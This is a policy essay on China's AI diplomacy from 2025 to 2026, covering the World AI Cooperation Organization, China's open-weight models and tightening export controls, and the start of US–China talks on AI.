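At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international organisation, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports. In the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the government published at the conference on 26 July, officials wrote that AI *can be* an international public good, which leaves open whether it already is one.

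A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "AI Plus", a plan for putting AI into industry, science, consumer products, public services and government. It set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are loose, since a phone with an unused AI assistant might count. In a section on cooperation with other countries, the State Council also told officials to treat AI as an international public good. But most of the plan is about the Chinese economy, and it resembles what a state would do if it followed Ding's theory to outgrow its rivals.

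Xi Jinping made the fullest statement of the policy in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said China was committed to providing international public goods "relating to AI", according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries. Xinhua added that China's open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times.

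| Chinese offer | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep people out? | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training places** | Yes | Yes | The state |
| **Weather warnings** | No | Yes, country by country | The state |
| **Open models** | No | Not after release | Companies |

Only the open models come close to what economists call a public good, and companies fund them. The training places are a small amount of foreign aid. A thousand places a year among more than a hundred developing countries averages fewer than ten each.

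### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries founded the organisation Li proposed by signing an agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent body based in Shanghai that will promote international cooperation and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services among its aims. The ministry mentions no power to inspect laboratories, bind companies or make members share their models, so the organisation looks more like a forum and a channel for aid than a regulator.

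China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The United States, Canada, Britain and every member of the European Union did not join. Eight more countries, including Viet Nam, Iran and Tanzania, had signed by the end of July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November China became the first to ratify the agreement. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that China would now work to get the organisation running, so the organisation had probably done little by then.

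António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. But he also said that a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, and that every nation needed a seat at the table. That handful includes China as much as the United States. The new body operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although Xi called in the same speech for recognition of the UN's role. Founding a separate organisation in Shanghai gives China more influence than it would have over a UN one.

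### What China gains, and what it keeps

China's open models benefit China as well as foreign users. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists several of the benefits to China. Developers abroad who build on Qwen may buy Chinese cloud services and think better of China. Start-ups that release open models attract attention, investors and staff. A company short of chips can let users run its model on their own machines, which leaves more of its computing power for training the next one. Cheap open models also undercut the high prices that American laboratories charge. The models are just as useful to a clinic in Kenya whatever the motives behind them, and American companies have similar motives when they release weights. But China's policy could change if the benefits shrank.

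Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also have closed models alongside their open ones. The Chinese government has become stricter about technology leaving the country. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the government tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

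On 8 July, nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had been meeting the three companies to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed that developers register basic open-source tools, submit more advanced ones to security reviews, and keep the most sensitive models in China or unpublished. In his Shanghai speech, Xi urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

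Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, wrote that Beijing was offering more to the world while tightening its control over its best technology. MacCarthy went further and said that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. Webster pointed out that Xi had asked for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. He doubts that China will close the models out of fear of dissidents, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks hacking tools are a more likely reason. So far events support him, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model in the world, on 4 November.

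China's own market is much less open. According to MacCarthy, the government has not approved any American model for use there, and it recently told people to uninstall Anthropic's. Companies must pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 filings by the end of 2025. China therefore has a more literal licensing system than the one MacCarthy describes in the United States. Much of the Chinese system exists to control political content. Foreigners who download a Chinese model also get the political restrictions its developers trained into it, though they can modify the model.

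### Talks between the two governments

Despite this, the two governments have begun to talk about AI. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its aim was to agree on good practice so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (Brookings, 2026). MacCarthy hoped the talks would start before the Shanghai conference in July. They began in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

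During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The channel resembles the hotline Graylin had suggested. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying the new dialogue had begun. By early December, neither government had announced a binding agreement on AI.

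These talks are about AI's dangers, and neither side has offered to share technology in them. If they achieved Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals, they might reduce sharing, because nobody can control who uses a model once it can be downloaded. To avoid this, MacCarthy suggests that independent auditors test every model for risks in hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The United States would require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to host foreign open models only if they had passed. China might adopt a similar system or accept the American one. Most safe open models would then remain available in both countries, but a dangerous one could still spread from a site elsewhere.

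### Whether the labels fit

The label "national asset" fits only part of what the United States does. It closely fit Mythos 5 in late June, when only approved American organisations could use the model, and it fits the most advanced chips, which the government will not let Nvidia sell to China. Most American AI is a club good that companies sell to nearly anyone who pays. When the government banned foreign access to Fable 5 in June, it restored worldwide access within three weeks, partly because a longer ban would have damaged the industry it wants to win.

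The phrase "international public good" fits China's open models fairly well, although companies supply them and the state merely allows it. It does not fit the closed models, the Manus order or the discussions in the commerce ministry. Xi's wording is more accurate than the slogan, because a country can provide some AI-related public goods and keep the rest of its AI for itself.

Both governments are more willing to share where they are behind. The Trump administration promotes open models, in which American companies trail Chinese ones by about three months. China calls for openness in AI, where its best models trail America's and it needs foreign chips. But China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need, and it imposed export controls on them. It suspended those controls until November 2026 as part of its truce with the United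 States.

The pattern has exceptions, since the United States sells its leading commercial models worldwide and lets China buy the H200. But the pattern gives reason to doubt that China would keep publishing its best models if one of its laboratories took the overall lead.
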